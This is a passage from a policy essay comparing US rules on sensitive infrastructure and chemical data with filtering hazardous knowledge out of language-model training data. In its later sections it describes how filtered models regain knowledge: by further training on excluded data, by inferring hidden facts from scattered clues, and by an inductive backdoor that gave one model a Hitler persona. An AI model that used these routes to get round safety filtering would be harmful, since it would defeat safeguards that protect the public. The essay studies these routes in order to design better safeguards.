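The final rule, published in August 2000, is still in force as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000). It allows people to read the scenarios on paper in federal reading rooms, but not to remove or mechanically copy them. Visitors may see the scenarios for up to 10 facilities a month anywhere in the country, plus those for facilities that could affect the area where they live or work. EPA's website may show only less sensitive details, such as the wind speed and terrain that a scenario assumes. People can also check online whether an address might be within reach of an accident.

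The rule made access slower, smaller in scale and less anonymous, but it did not make the scenarios secret.

| | Internet posting | Federal reading room |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the reader | A few minutes online | A trip during opening hours |
| Scale | Every facility, in searchable form | 10 facilities a month, plus local ones |
| Anonymity | No record of who searched | Official identification and a signed record |

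At 10 a month, one person would need 125 years to read the scenarios for 15,000 facilities. But a group could share the work, and the rule does not stop private citizens from publishing what they learn. Logomasini, in *Internet, EPA and Terrorism?*, criticised Congress for failing to ban everyone from posting the scenarios and warned that the rule might well ensure that someone posted them.

Few people seem to use the rooms. EPA's *Proposed Information Collection Request; Comment Request; Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2025) counts 55 rooms and estimates 377 respondents, including state and local agencies as well as the public. Even if all 377 visited in a single year, each room would average about seven visitors. The figure is a paperwork estimate rather than a count of visitors, but it fits EPA's earlier finding that people rarely ask for records on paper.

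The Center for Public Integrity reported one argument that completely anonymous online access is hard to defend after the September 2001 attacks, and another that the present system is "overly burdensome" for people trying to protect their families. The address service is a sensible compromise because a resident can use it to answer their most urgent question, but it gives little help to someone comparing plants across the country.

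### The plans after September 2001

The 1999 law covered only the scenarios. EPA had put other parts of the plans online, including accident histories and descriptions of safety equipment, but removed them after the September 2001 attacks. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2005), the nonprofit OMB Watch asked for them under the Freedom of Information Act, waited two years for EPA to decide its appeal, and sued in June 2005. EPA released the plans the following month. Years later the Data Liberation Project, which obtains government datasets for public use, requested EPA's database and published it, according to its *DLP Dispatch #5*.

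EPA has repeatedly changed its rules on who can get chemical hazard information from facilities. Its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) recounts that a 2017 rule told facilities to give this information to anyone who asked. EPA revoked the requirement in 2019, citing the Justice Department's argument that gathering scattered public facts in one place can help criminals. In 2024 it again required facilities to provide the information on request, but only to people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of the facility.

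That year EPA also launched the RMP Public Data Tool, a searchable website with a map. It contained most of the information in the plans, but not the scenarios, which stayed in the reading rooms. Coming Clean (2025), a coalition of environmental and health groups, quotes an industry request that EPA "shut down and remove" the tool. EPA took it offline late on a Friday in April 2025, according to Jacobin's *Trump’s EPA Has Made It Harder to Track Toxic Chemical Plants* (2025).

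The information remained available after EPA removed it. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative had copied the plans in late 2024 and now offers a searchable archive, *Risk Management Plans*. Another coalition added the facilities to its own online map, which shows how close they are to schools and hospitals, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource*. But an archive gradually goes out of date, and residents have to know that it exists, so EPA's removal still made current, official information harder to get.

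In February 2026 EPA proposed to bring the tool back without its map and to let people search only by county or facility name. Facilities would no longer have to answer individual requests. EPA also asked for views on closing the tool permanently, but acknowledged that this might violate the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to post certain records that people request repeatedly. The comment period ended in May, and EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*, last updated in July, lists the tool as offline. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November, according to The Atlanta Focal's *EPA Proposal Could Weaken Chemical Safety Transparency Two Years After BioLab Fire* (2026).

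The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, supports tighter limits and told EPA that too much transparency can help terrorists and hostile states decide which infrastructure to attack. The Society of Environmental Journalists answers such arguments by saying that the data is already easy to find, whatever rules Congress or EPA makes. This answer is strong for the data tool's contents, which several groups have copied, but weaker for the complete scenarios.

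Evidence about actual attacks does not settle the dispute. EPA knows of no new data linking publication of sensitive parts of the plans to more crime or more deliberate releases. It cites a 2021 study by Matteo Iaiani and colleagues that documented 84 deliberate incidents in the chemical and petrochemical industries. Excluding transport and pipelines, none was a terrorist attack in North America after the 1970s. But such attacks are so rare that even a large increase in risk could go unnoticed for decades. The government has also never put the full scenarios online, so nobody has observed the effect of doing so.

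### RAND's two tests

Agencies also removed some maps and location data from their websites. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which provides maps and imagery to the US military, sponsored a study by the research institute RAND of how much such data would help an attacker. The study, *Mapping the Risks* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004), assessed the data's usefulness, meaning how well it would meet an attacker's needs, and its uniqueness, meaning whether an attacker could get similar data elsewhere.

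The RAND team began with 465 federal programmes, offices and projects that published geospatial data, searched more than 5,000 federal websites, and selected 629 datasets for closer examination, according to *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*. To test whether the federal information was unique, the team looked through more than 2,000 web pages and found more than 300 sources outside the federal government that offered similar information. RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) lists companies, universities, state and local governments and foreign organisations among these sources.

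Fewer than 1% of the 629 datasets (six at most) appeared to have notable value to an attacker because they were both useful and unique. Agencies had removed these before the results came out, according to Nextgov's *Rand* (2004). The rest were often not detailed or current enough for an attack, and attackers had other ways to get what they needed.

These are analysts' judgments, and no experiment showed what a real attacker could do with the data. Still, the review gives a good reason to look for substitutes before removing information. If an agency considers only how useful a map would be to an attacker, it may take the map away from engineers and emergency planners while the attacker downloads a similar one from a state government.

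A dataset fails RAND's uniqueness test if an attacker can get similar information elsewhere. The Justice Department was more concerned with how much time and skill it takes to find the pieces of information and make sense of them. Both questions matter for filtering, because a language model can reduce that time and skill even if it contains no secrets.

### Applying the tests to a filter

To apply the usefulness test, a developer would estimate how much a document improves a model's ability to help with a harmful task. A model might learn a lot that an attacker needs from a dull technical paper and almost nothing from a vivid news report about a chemical attack.

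Uniqueness is more complicated because a substitute can be inside or outside the training data. If 50 other documents in the dataset explain the same fact, removing only one will probably make little difference, so the filter has to catch most of them. Text removed from the dataset usually remains on the web, where other developers and a filtered model's search tool can still find it.

Someone with access to a model's parameters can also train it on what the developer left out. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening with Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences. Its developers excluded the genomes of a large group of viruses, including those that infect humans, and the model did poorly on related prediction tasks. Researchers then trained it further on some data of the excluded kind, and its predictions improved. Evo 2 is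 a specialised biological model, so the effect may not be the same size in language models. But the experiment shows why leaving data out of one model gives limited protection if people can still obtain the data.

Applied strictly, the uniqueness test would rule out most filtering, because nearly every document in a web dataset is also available elsewhere. That would be right if models only reproduced documents.

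### The argument from friction

Friction is the time, skill and effort needed to use information. A reader of a technical paper has to understand its vocabulary, notice what it leaves out and realise when they have misread it. A model can do much of this for them, and filtering its training data can make it worse at doing so, even though every source document is still public.

An evaluation should therefore compare the help people can get with and without the filter. In an invented example, 100 people attempt something harmful. Four would succeed using documents and a search engine, twelve using an unfiltered model, and six using a filtered model that can search the web. The unfiltered model adds eight successes, and the filter prevents six of them. If all 100 people could download an equally capable unfiltered model from another company, the filter might prevent none.

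In filtering Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI aimed not to extend what freely available models could do. This amounts to applying RAND's uniqueness test to a model's abilities instead of to documents. The test requires little of developers if the freely available models are already dangerous, and each developer can use the others as an excuse. But a developer whose new model is much more capable than anything people can download has a strong reason to filter, because the model's help would be unique.

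EPA's figures give some support to the argument from friction. For years people could request records from local committees, but hardly anyone did, while a website that explained the data drew a large audience. But most of these people were members of the public with a passing interest. Someone prepared to spend months on an attack will tolerate far more inconvenience, so the same obstacle may discourage a much smaller share of attackers.

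The obstacle may also shrink as agents take over more of the searching. An agent that runs on a filtered model may miss errors or choose poor sources because the model knows less about the subject. A very capable model could avoid some of these mistakes by reading widely before it answers. Filtering then delays people who seek the knowledge and makes them more likely to fail, but it does not make the knowledge impossible to obtain.

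A filter also adds less friction than a reading room. It makes help from the model harder to get, but it does not limit how many questions a person asks or record who asked them. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can add both controls, but one that releases an open-weight model cannot, so it depends more on the friction the filter creates.

Making public information harder to get is still worthwhile against people with harmful intentions and little skill, but it also hinders honest users with little skill. EPA saw the same pattern in 2000, when it warned that experts could reconstruct the scenarios but the public was unlikely to. A developer should therefore filter out public information only on subjects where the possible harm is severe.

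### Public, hard-to-find and unpublished material

A filter achieves more when the material is hard to get without the model. Some hazardous information is in textbooks, encyclopaedias and popular websites. Because many documents repeat it, a filter must remove a lot of text to keep a model from learning it, and a simple search will still find it. Filtering this information can still weaken the model's explanations, but it removes more ordinary science and gives less protection than filtering information that is harder to find.

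Other material is public but hard to find. It may be in an old technical report, a small archive or a paper in a language that few specialists read. Someone looking for it has to know that it exists, or at least which words to search for. A model trained on it could supply the contents in answer to a plain question, without the user learning where they came from. Removing a few documents from the training data may prevent this.

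The case for protection is strongest for unpublished material, such as a company's private site assessment or new laboratory data, because it can be both useful and unavailable elsewhere. But a filter for web text will seldom encounter it. The people who hold the material have much more influence than the filter does, because publication is hard to reverse. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to control a narrow set of new biological data before AI developers can generally obtain it, with stricter rules for riskier data.

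Developers sometimes train on text that is not on the open web, such as archives they license and files their customers supply. A web dataset may also include a leaked document that its owner has since taken down. Filtering matters most in these cases, because the model could otherwise become the easiest remaining way to get the information. Developers should check such collections more strictly than ordinary web pages, and might reasonably remove a doubtful document that they would have kept had it come from a textbook.

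For the web text that makes up most of a training dataset, a filter is most useful for material that is public but hard to find. But it is also most likely to miss this material, because a poorly scanned report or a paper in an uncommon language may look nothing like the classifier's training examples. Better search tools will also make some of this material easy to find, so a filtering decision that makes sense this year may not in two years.

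A developer could test how easy a flagged document's contents are to find by giving reviewers without specialist training a few hours to look for them, using ordinary search tools and the best models that anyone can already download. If most reviewers succeed within minutes, removing the document will achieve little. If they fail even after a specialist tells them what to look for, the document should be among the first removed, and the developer should look for similar ones that the filter missed.

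## Dangerous knowledge assembled from harmless pieces

Aggregation, also called the mosaic effect, occurs when individually harmless items combine to create sensitive knowledge. It weakens any system that sorts documents individually, as CUI designation and most training data filters do. A reviewer checking whether a document's contents are available elsewhere will usually look for another document that states the same facts, and may overlook a set of documents that reveals them only in combination.

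For example, a 1982 court case concerned the Navy's refusal to release the total quantities of prescription drugs it had supplied to the medical office of the US Congress. The records named no patients, but someone who knew what each drug was for could have used the totals to learn intimate details of patients' care. The Department of Justice reports that the court sided with the Navy.

### When a compilation needs protection

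The most explicit rules on aggregation come from the classification system. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), which applies to NASA, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items only if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the normal standard for classification and that the separate items do not already reveal.

Some rules for unclassified information follow the same idea. They protect, for example, federal lists of vital transport assets and new text that reveals both a chemical facility's identity and its weaknesses.

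Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, argued in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991) that officials should rarely need to classify a compilation of unclassified items. He compared a secret to a picture cut into puzzle pieces. Under the "keystone" principle, if the whole picture is classified, at least one piece must be too, or an adversary could collect the unclassified pieces and put them together. If a compilation reveals a secret, someone probably made the mistake of leaving every piece unclassified.

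Quist treated a compilation differently if an expert had added something to it. A clerk can list the road distances between towns, but a technical handbook requires a specialist to judge which values to trust. That judgment is new information, so officials can assess whether it needs protection. A filter's ranked list of flagged documents is like the handbook because the ranking also adds information.

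He did not think a compilation should be classified just because it took a lot of routine work to produce. The Justice Department leaned toward the opposite view in 2000, when it objected to "one-stop shopping" for chemical accident scenarios. His position makes sense against a foreign intelligence service, which has staff to do routine work, and the department's against a lone attacker, who may give up if he has to do that work himself.

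Quist also argued from arithmetic that if releasing each item does no damage, releasing a thousand of them does none either. But he noted an exception for items whose benefits each outweigh a small risk, because the risks may add up while the benefits overlap. Suppose 50 articles explain the same useful fact, which is worth 10 points to readers however many articles explain it. Each article also contains a different clue to something hazardous, which does 1 point of harm. Releasing any one article does more good than harm, but releasing all 50 does 50 points of harm for the same 10 points of benefit.

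- One article judged alone: benefit 10, harm 1
- All 50 articles together: benefit 10, harm 50

A reviewer who judges each article alone will keep all 50, even though keeping just one would preserve all of the benefit with a fiftieth of the harm. Web text is highly repetitive, so a training dataset could easily contain groups like this. However, these numbers are invented, and in practice the clues often overlap as much as the benefits do.

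### Why reviewers miss it

A reviewer can miss a connection because the rules tell them to look at too little text. The Defense Department marked documents paragraph by paragraph, but the Energy Department did not do this for nuclear weapons information, partly because the meaning of one paragraph can depend on the others. Quist suspected that the Defense Department relied on classifying whole compilations to correct errors caused by its paragraph markings.

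Quist wanted reviewers to assume that every reader is highly qualified in the field and knows everything already released about it. Few reviewers know that much themselves, and the amount of released material keeps growing. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Navy had told its classifiers to consider compilations of information because Navy systems carried so much data.

Records that are harmless individually can reveal a secret total. A 1959 Atomic Energy Commission bulletin, which Quist quotes, describes production and shipping records that each cover a trivial amount of material but together reveal the scale of a programme. The commission's solution was to classify enough of the records that nobody could work out the total from the rest. Officials then have to choose a cut-off, which can be arbitrary. Quist cites a puzzle about 500 missile silos in which the location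 of one is unclassified but the full set of locations is classified, and nobody had settled how to treat a list of 23, 498 or 499.

Training data filters have the same weaknesses. A document-level classifier gives a page the same score whatever else is in the dataset, so it cannot detect when a harmless page completes a dangerous set. A token-level filter classifies even smaller units, and though it may use the surrounding words as context, it does not use other documents. A developer could partly compensate by grouping the retained documents by subject and asking specialists what each group reveals. That would work for a few high-priority subjects, but not for hundreds of millions of documents.

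### The mosaic argument and its critics

Intelligence agencies do piece together secrets from small bits of information. In a 1978 case that Quist quotes, a federal appeals court compared their work to "the construction of a mosaic" from thousands of seemingly harmless pieces. Jaffer (2010) observes in *The Mosaic Theory* that nobody disputes this as a statement of fact. The controversy is over officials using it to argue for withholding a particular piece.

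David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, published the first detailed study of the mosaic theory in 2005. In his abstract, reprinted in FreeGovInfo's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, he calls the theory "essentially valid" but says agencies have applied it in ways that are unfalsifiable and open to abuse. Agencies had used it more aggressively since September 2001, and Pozen wanted judges to examine claims based on it more closely than precedent required.

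The argument is hard to refute because a requester does not know what other pieces an adversary holds. For instance, an agency could refuse to release a canteen's food orders because they might help someone estimate how many people work in the building. The agency might be right, but similar reasoning would cover the building's parking spaces, electricity bills and cleaning contracts, and eventually nearly everything the agency does.

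Agencies reasonably reply that listing the other pieces would complete the mosaic for anyone reading the court file. This justifies keeping the explanation confidential but not leaving it out, because a judge can read it privately and decide whether the connection is real.

In *Taylor v. Department of the Army*, a 1982 case that Quist discusses, a reporter asked for the readiness ratings of 168 major combat units. Under the Army's own regulation, the ratings for a single unit were unclassified. A trial judge ordered their release, noting that different people could request them one at a time. The appeals court reversed the order, deferring to the Army's reading of its regulation and accepting that the full list was more sensitive than its parts. By then the Army had also classified the individual ratings, as the keystone principle would have required from the start.

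Outsiders struggle to find out how agencies use the mosaic theory. *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019) concerned a request for the FBI's records on its use of the theory. The D.C. Circuit overturned a ruling for the FBI because the bureau had not adequately explained how it handled the request, but the court did not rule on the theory itself. According to Judge Williams's opinion in the case, FBI director William Webster described a test in 1982 that the bureau called Operation Mosaic.

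In June 2026 a group of grid operators and utilities made a version of this argument when they asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for stronger protection of Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII). ISO New England's *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information* (2026) warns that disclosures that look low-risk "may compound" when someone applies advanced analysis to all of them. This is plausible, but the petition supports it with examples of large data breaches and gives no case of low-risk disclosures compounding.

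The petitioners argue more convincingly that one operator's computer model of how power flows through the grid often contains details of its neighbours' facilities, so someone refused by a careful operator could get the same details from a less careful one. FERC could check for this overlap by comparing two operators' files.

A filter designer who accepted the mosaic argument without limits would have to remove most of chemistry, since every textbook chapter helps a reader understand hazardous chemistry to some degree. Before removing harmless-looking text on these grounds, a developer should have specialists describe the dangerous inference and the other material it needs, then test whether the inference is harder to make without the text. If the specialists cannot describe the inference, the developer has no good reason to remove the text.

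### The Nth Country Experiment

Removing text also does little if readers can work out its contents from general principles. In 1964 the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to study this problem. The laboratory asked a few recent physics PhDs with no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive using only public information. By 1967 they had produced a design that the laboratory considered credible.

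The physicists collected scattered pieces of an existing design and used established science to derive much of what they could not find. Removing any single open document would not have stopped them, because the design did not depend on one. Removing the underlying physics would have meant removing much of the subject.

The experiment is good evidence that keeping documents secret cannot keep a design from capable scientists indefinitely, but it is poor evidence that secrecy fails to stop people without their training. The participants had years of education in physics and knew that a working design was possible. When they proposed tests, the laboratory's specialists gave them calculated results. They also built nothing, so the experiment did not show that they could have obtained the materials or made a working device.

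### A city worked out from distances

A language model can also combine information from separate documents, and it may do so during training without writing down any reasoning. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this with a harmless puzzle in *Connecting the Dots*. They gave five well-known cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and trained a model to predict the distances and directions between them and other cities.

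If City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, it lies on a circle around Sydney. Its distance from a second city narrows the possibilities to the two points where the circles cross, and a third distance usually leaves only one. No single distance identifies the city, and a filter searching for statements that City 50337 is Paris would find none.

The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on 25,225 examples each, or about 5,000 for each hidden city. They used only reference cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so a nearby city could not reveal the answer, and added small errors to the distances. Then they asked which country each hidden city was in, what it was called and what people ate there. The models consistently beat a baseline that accounted for lucky guesses, although the training data contained no such questions and the models could not reason in writing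 before they answered.

Treutlein and colleagues found similar abilities in four other tasks. Models worked out how biased a coin was from individual flips, and identified a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the team compared them, but both models were unreliable, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some functions.

Inference was probably easier in this experiment than it would be for a model pretrained on filtered data. The model saw thousands of examples of one kind of relationship, whereas clues to a hazardous fact might be rare and scattered among billions of unrelated sentences. It also already knew a lot about Paris, so it only had to connect a new name to a familiar concept. A model trained on filtered data might lack the relevant concept.

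Later work supports this distinction. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that in many such experiments fine-tuning mainly steers a model towards a general concept. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model on 90 personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Each detail was harmless and none identified Hitler, yet the model adopted a Hitler persona. A filter that checked each detail separately would have kept all 90. But again, the model already knew about Hitler.

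A hidden fact can also survive because a filter missed some direct statements of it. In *Are LLMs Too Smart for Their Own Good?*, Ahmadi, Green and colleagues (2024) removed about 70% of the references to a piece of software from a defence contractor's design documents. They then fine-tuned a model on questions and answers generated from those documents, and it correctly named the software when asked. The paper warns that models can deduce sensitive facts from scattered data, but this model may have learned the answer from the roughly 30% of references that remained. The team also asked only one question about the software.

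Developers need to know whether a filter missed direct statements of a hazardous fact or the model inferred it from clues, because the remedies differ. A better classifier could find the missed statements, but to prevent the inference, developers would have to remove clues that may be useful in themselves.

### Biological models and the missing keystone

In biology, it may be impossible to know which data to filter out. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concluded that, for models trained on biological data such as genetic sequences, nobody can pick out in advance a small set of data points whose removal would block certain risky predictions, such as greater virulence in a virus, but leave related beneficial ones intact. Researchers cannot easily tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a prediction, and the same patterns may help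 a model judge both whether a virus is dangerous and whether a vaccine is safe.

The main alternative is to leave out large amounts of data. The National Academies considered this impractical and more likely to hinder research, because models depend on data for their abilities. Broad exclusion can also weaken a model's predictions. Bloomfield and colleagues reported this effect in Evo 2, whose developers left out a large group of viruses.

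The finding does not transfer directly to language models, because text can state a specialist fact outright, while a model trained on genetic sequences has to find patterns across many of them. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter worked because explicit statements of specialist facts appear in few documents. But when a language model infers a fact from patterns across many documents, its developer faces a similar problem. The keystone principle requires someone to know which piece completes the hazardous knowledge, and a model may be able to complete it in several ways.

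### Chemistry and infrastructure

The National Academies also contrasted biology with chess and Go, where a system can improve without more data because all the rules are known. The rules of biology are largely unknown, so a model has to learn from data. Chemistry falls in between. A chemist can use general principles to predict how an unfamiliar molecule will behave, but those predictions are often approximate, and experiments regularly contradict them.

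Infrastructure is different because no general principle determines the layout of a particular site. Someone who understands every pump and valve on the market still does not know which ones a particular plant has, where they are or whether they work. Even someone who knows the locations of 499 missile silos cannot deduce the location of the 500th unless the silos follow a pattern. A model that has never encountered a site's details can describe a typical site but has to guess about the real one.

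A model could still infer some site details from other evidence, as the fine-tuned models did with City 50337. Permits, photographs and news reports may each reveal part of a layout. Unlike deducing the layout from engineering principles, this kind of inference depends on documents about that site. If a filter removes enough of them, the model can't piece the layout together from them. Site details also go out of date, unlike chemical principles.

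Chemical knowledge is therefore probably harder to filter than infrastructure knowledge. To keep a capable model from deriving a hazardous fact, a developer might have to remove general chemistry that students, doctors and firefighters need. A developer could remove documents about a site's vulnerabilities with little loss of other knowledge. But this comparison is based on the nature of the subjects, and no experiment has tested it. Filtering infrastructure knowledge is difficult in another way, because a model with search tools can look for site details that were never in its training data.

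The contrast between site details and chemical knowledge is also not absolute. Many plants follow the same engineering standards, so a model may correctly guess common features of a site. And like site details, some chemical knowledge is hard to infer, because the conditions under which a process works well may depend on trial and error. A filter for chemical hazards would probably achieve the most by concentrating on the results of that trial and error.

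### Facts, procedures and hands-on skill

A difficult task, even a harmless one like baking bread, requires facts, procedures and hands-on skill, and a filter affects each differently.

| Kind of knowledge | In baking | How far a model could work it out | What a filter could remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The temperature that kills yeast | Sometimes, from related facts | Documents that state it |
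| Procedure | The order and timing of the steps | Often in outline, less reliably in detail | Complete accounts, though fragments may remain |
| Hands-on skill | Judging by touch whether dough is ready | Only partly, since people learn much of it by practice | Guides and discussions of what goes wrong |

The WMDP benchmark mostly tests factual knowledge, so a filtered model could score poorly on it and still produce a workable procedure by reasoning from general science. Developers should therefore test whether a filtered model can plan a task and diagnose mistakes, using harmless tasks of similar difficulty where possible.

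The need for hands-on skill gives some protection regardless of the filter. The National Academies expected that someone who adapted a biological model to cause harm would still face significant barriers to building and testing its designs. A model can lower these barriers by explaining why an attempt failed, especially if it can interpret photographs. It cannot practise for the user or supply materials, though automated laboratories could reduce how much practice a person needs.

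### What stronger reasoning might change

Treutlein and colleagues tested models that are old by the standards of 2026. Newer models can reason at length before they answer, which could weaken a filter. Even if a model inferred nothing during training, it could derive a missing fact when a user asks about it.

How often a model gets a derivation right depends heavily on its accuracy at each step. Suppose a derivation has 20 steps, the model is equally likely to get each one right, and a single mistake ruins the result.

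- 95% accuracy at each step: 0.95²⁰ = 36% chance of a correct result
- 99% accuracy at each step: 0.99²⁰ = 82% chance of a correct result

A small gain in accuracy more than doubles the success rate, and a model that checks its own work could do better still. Such a model can often confirm a mathematical result without outside help, but a plausible derivation in chemistry may be wrong for reasons that only an experiment would reveal, and a user without training may not know which answer to trust. Better reasoning is therefore likely to weaken a chemical filter more slowly than its effect on mathematics would suggest.

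Filtering could still make misuse harder in these conditions, because the user might need a more capable model, more computing power and more attempts. As Rathi and Radford point out, a long derivation also gives monitoring software more to examine, but such software cannot catch inferences a model makes silently during training.

The published experiments have measured filtering in small models and inference in fine-tuned ones. They have not established how much hazardous chemistry a frontier model could rederive after its developer filtered the pretraining data, or whether and how much that amount changes when the model has more time to reason.

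To test safely whether a large model can reconstruct filtered knowledge, a developer could remove a harmless branch of chemistry, such as the making of certain dyes, from its pretraining data while keeping general chemistry. Researchers could then ask the model to work out the missing facts and procedures, varying how long it may reason and whether it may search the web. They would need an unfiltered model for comparison. They would also need to search the training data carefully for documents the filter missed, because otherwise they could think the model had worked out a dye recipe that it had actually seen in training.

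## Need-to-know rules and access to a trained model

A federal agency can give a sensitive document to one person and refuse it to another, but a developer who filters the same text out of pretraining withholds it from everyone who uses the model, including toxicologists and emergency planners with good reasons to want it. To treat users differently, developers have to add controls after training, or someone has to control the data before developers obtain it.

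### Four tests for access

The need-to-know test for Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI) is strict. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, people outside the federal government have a need to know if they need specific CVI for chemical facility security work that the Department of Homeland Security has approved, funded, recommended or directed. People who train for that work, supervise it or give technical or legal advice on the federal requirements can also qualify. The department may require a background check or a non-disclosure agreement, limit some information to named people, or make an exception for someone the rule does not mention. The department's *Evaluating Need to Know for Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* adds that the person must be an authorised user.

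The test for Sensitive Security Information (SSI), in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Persons with a need to know*, is almost identical but concerns transport security. It is slightly broader for contractors, because a contract or grant from a state, local or tribal agency can also justify access.

Outsiders have a better chance of seeing Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII). After the September 2001 attacks, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) removed many infrastructure documents from its public files and told people to request them under the Freedom of Information Act. But the Act typically exempted such documents from release, so in 2003 FERC created a separate route for people with a legitimate need (FERC, 2020). Applicants must explain their need and sign a non-disclosure agreement, but they do not have to work on a government security programme.

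The CUI programme's default test for sharing a document is a lawful government purpose. This is broader than a need-to-know test because nobody has to show that a particular task requires the document. But under the Code of Federal Regulations, sharing must also comply with the law behind the category, so the need-to-know tests for CVI and SSI still apply within the programme. The default test matters mainly for categories whose own laws set no stricter one.

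The differences are clearest for someone outside government, such as a university engineer without public funding who wants to study how well a site would withstand a storm.

| Information | What the engineer must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| CVI | A chemical security task that requires specific information | Refusal, unless the department makes an exception |
| SSI | A transport security task that requires specific information | Refusal, unless an agency supports the work |
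| CEII | A particular need, and why the work is impossible without the information | FERC weighs the need against the sensitivity |
| Other CUI | A lawful government purpose | Depends on whether an agency recognises the study as serving one |

### One CEII request

Suppose the engineer wants a detailed file about a regional power grid that a utility has submitted to FERC. Some people could skip the full application. A utility can get information about its own facilities, and landowners can get detailed maps of a project near their property without signing an agreement. Participants in a FERC case can ask the company that filed the document. The engineer belongs to none of these groups, so she follows the general procedure in the Code of Federal Regulations:

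1. She sends FERC's CEII coordinator a signed request with her contact details, any other names she has used and the organisation she represents.
2. She explains why her study depends on the file, whether other information would do, how long she needs it and whether the request is urgent.
3. She signs a non-disclosure agreement and a statement that her answers are accurate.
4. FERC tells the utility about the request and gives it at least five business days to comment.
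5. The coordinator checks that the file is CEII, weighs her need against its sensitivity and decides whether to attach conditions.
6. If the coordinator approves the request, FERC notifies the utility at least five business days before releasing the file and responds to any objections it has rejected.

FERC (2025) also asks on the application form for the names of colleagues who need the file, with a signed agreement for each. FERC tries to answer within the time limit for Freedom of Information Act requests, which is normally 20 working days. If it refuses, the engineer can appeal to FERC's general counsel and then go to court. If it approves her, she does not have to prove her identity or sign the agreement again for other requests that calendar year.

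Under FERC's *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information General Non-Disclosure Agreement*, she may use the file only for the purpose she gave and discuss it only with people FERC has approved to receive the same information. She may use it to advise others as long as she doesn't disclose it. If FERC asks in writing, she must return or destroy the file within 15 days. Violating the agreement could lead to a fine of up to $25,000 a day.

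FERC checks the engineer more closely before releasing the file than afterwards. In their June 2026 petition, ISO New England and other grid companies object that recipients do not have to show that they are protecting the information. They also complain that FERC has summarily dismissed objections to poorly justified requests. They want applicants to approach the grid operator first and FERC to act more like an appeals body. This would involve people who know the data well, but also give companies more control over who can study their systems.

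### Why the CUI programme loosened the test

Need-to-know rules work only if officials can predict who will find a document useful. The 9/11 Commission criticised this assumption in its 2004 report and urged agencies to give more weight to the harm from not sharing information. In early 2000, for example, the CIA learned that one suspected al-Qaeda member had a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody put the two men on a watchlist until August 2001, and both took part in the September 11 attacks.

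That case involved classified intelligence and several kinds of failure, but officials applied the lesson to unclassified information too. A presidential memorandum, White House (2009), argued that everyone defending the country had to be able to share sensitive information quickly. The Presidential Task Force on Controlled Unclassified Information then proposed a standard system to help federal agencies share information with each other and with state, local, tribal and foreign partners. According to the Information Sharing Environment's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) Expanded Beyond the ISE*, the task force's main recommendation covered all sensitive but unclassified information, not only information about terrorism.

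In its final regulation, *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016), the National Archives declined to list who could hold CUI. It explained that no simple rule, such as requiring citizenship or a security clearance, would suit every agency. Officials might need to send personal data to a contractor, technical specifications to a researcher or information about an epidemic to a foreign health organisation.

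In return, the government gave up checking whether each person needed each document. Under a need-to-know rule, a police analyst assigned to one industrial site would receive the report on that site. Under the broader test, an agency could reasonably share reports on every site in the region, because preventing attacks there is a lawful purpose. The analyst might then notice a pattern nobody had thought to look for, but a thief who broke into her account would also find far more reports.

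Recipients may also have weaker obligations. If an agency must share CUI for its mission but cannot get a formal agreement, it only has to tell the recipient that the government "strongly encourages" protection. By contrast, the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2026 that some officials had added needless limits on sharing.

### Why a filter cannot copy these rules

Each access test depends on the document, the person receiving it and the reason for sharing it. Developers filtering pretraining data can examine the document, but they do not yet know who will use the model or why. Whatever the model learns from a hazardous paper is in the parameters that serve every user. But if developers remove a paper on treating poisoning, the model cannot learn from it to help doctors.

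The conditions on access do not carry over to a trained model either. FERC can tell the engineer to destroy her file after the study, but a developer cannot remove one document from a trained model. If she trained a model on the file and the model could reproduce it, the model would arguably fall under her agreement, which covers any "derivative form" that copies or discloses CEII. She would then have to restrict access to the whole model, including the parts unrelated to the grid.

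Developers can still give users different levels of access, but only through something other than the filter. They have three main options.

| Arrangement | Who vets users | How finely it divides access | What a thief gets from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model with a restricted database | Whoever holds the documents | By person, document and purpose | A model without the restricted documents |
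| Separate general and specialist models | The developer or the institution running the specialist model | By model | The specialist knowledge, if the thief takes that model |
| One model with different safeguards | The developer | By user and subject | Everything the model knows |

The weights are the model's parameters. If a developer publishes them, everyone gets what the table lists for a thief.

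### A restricted database

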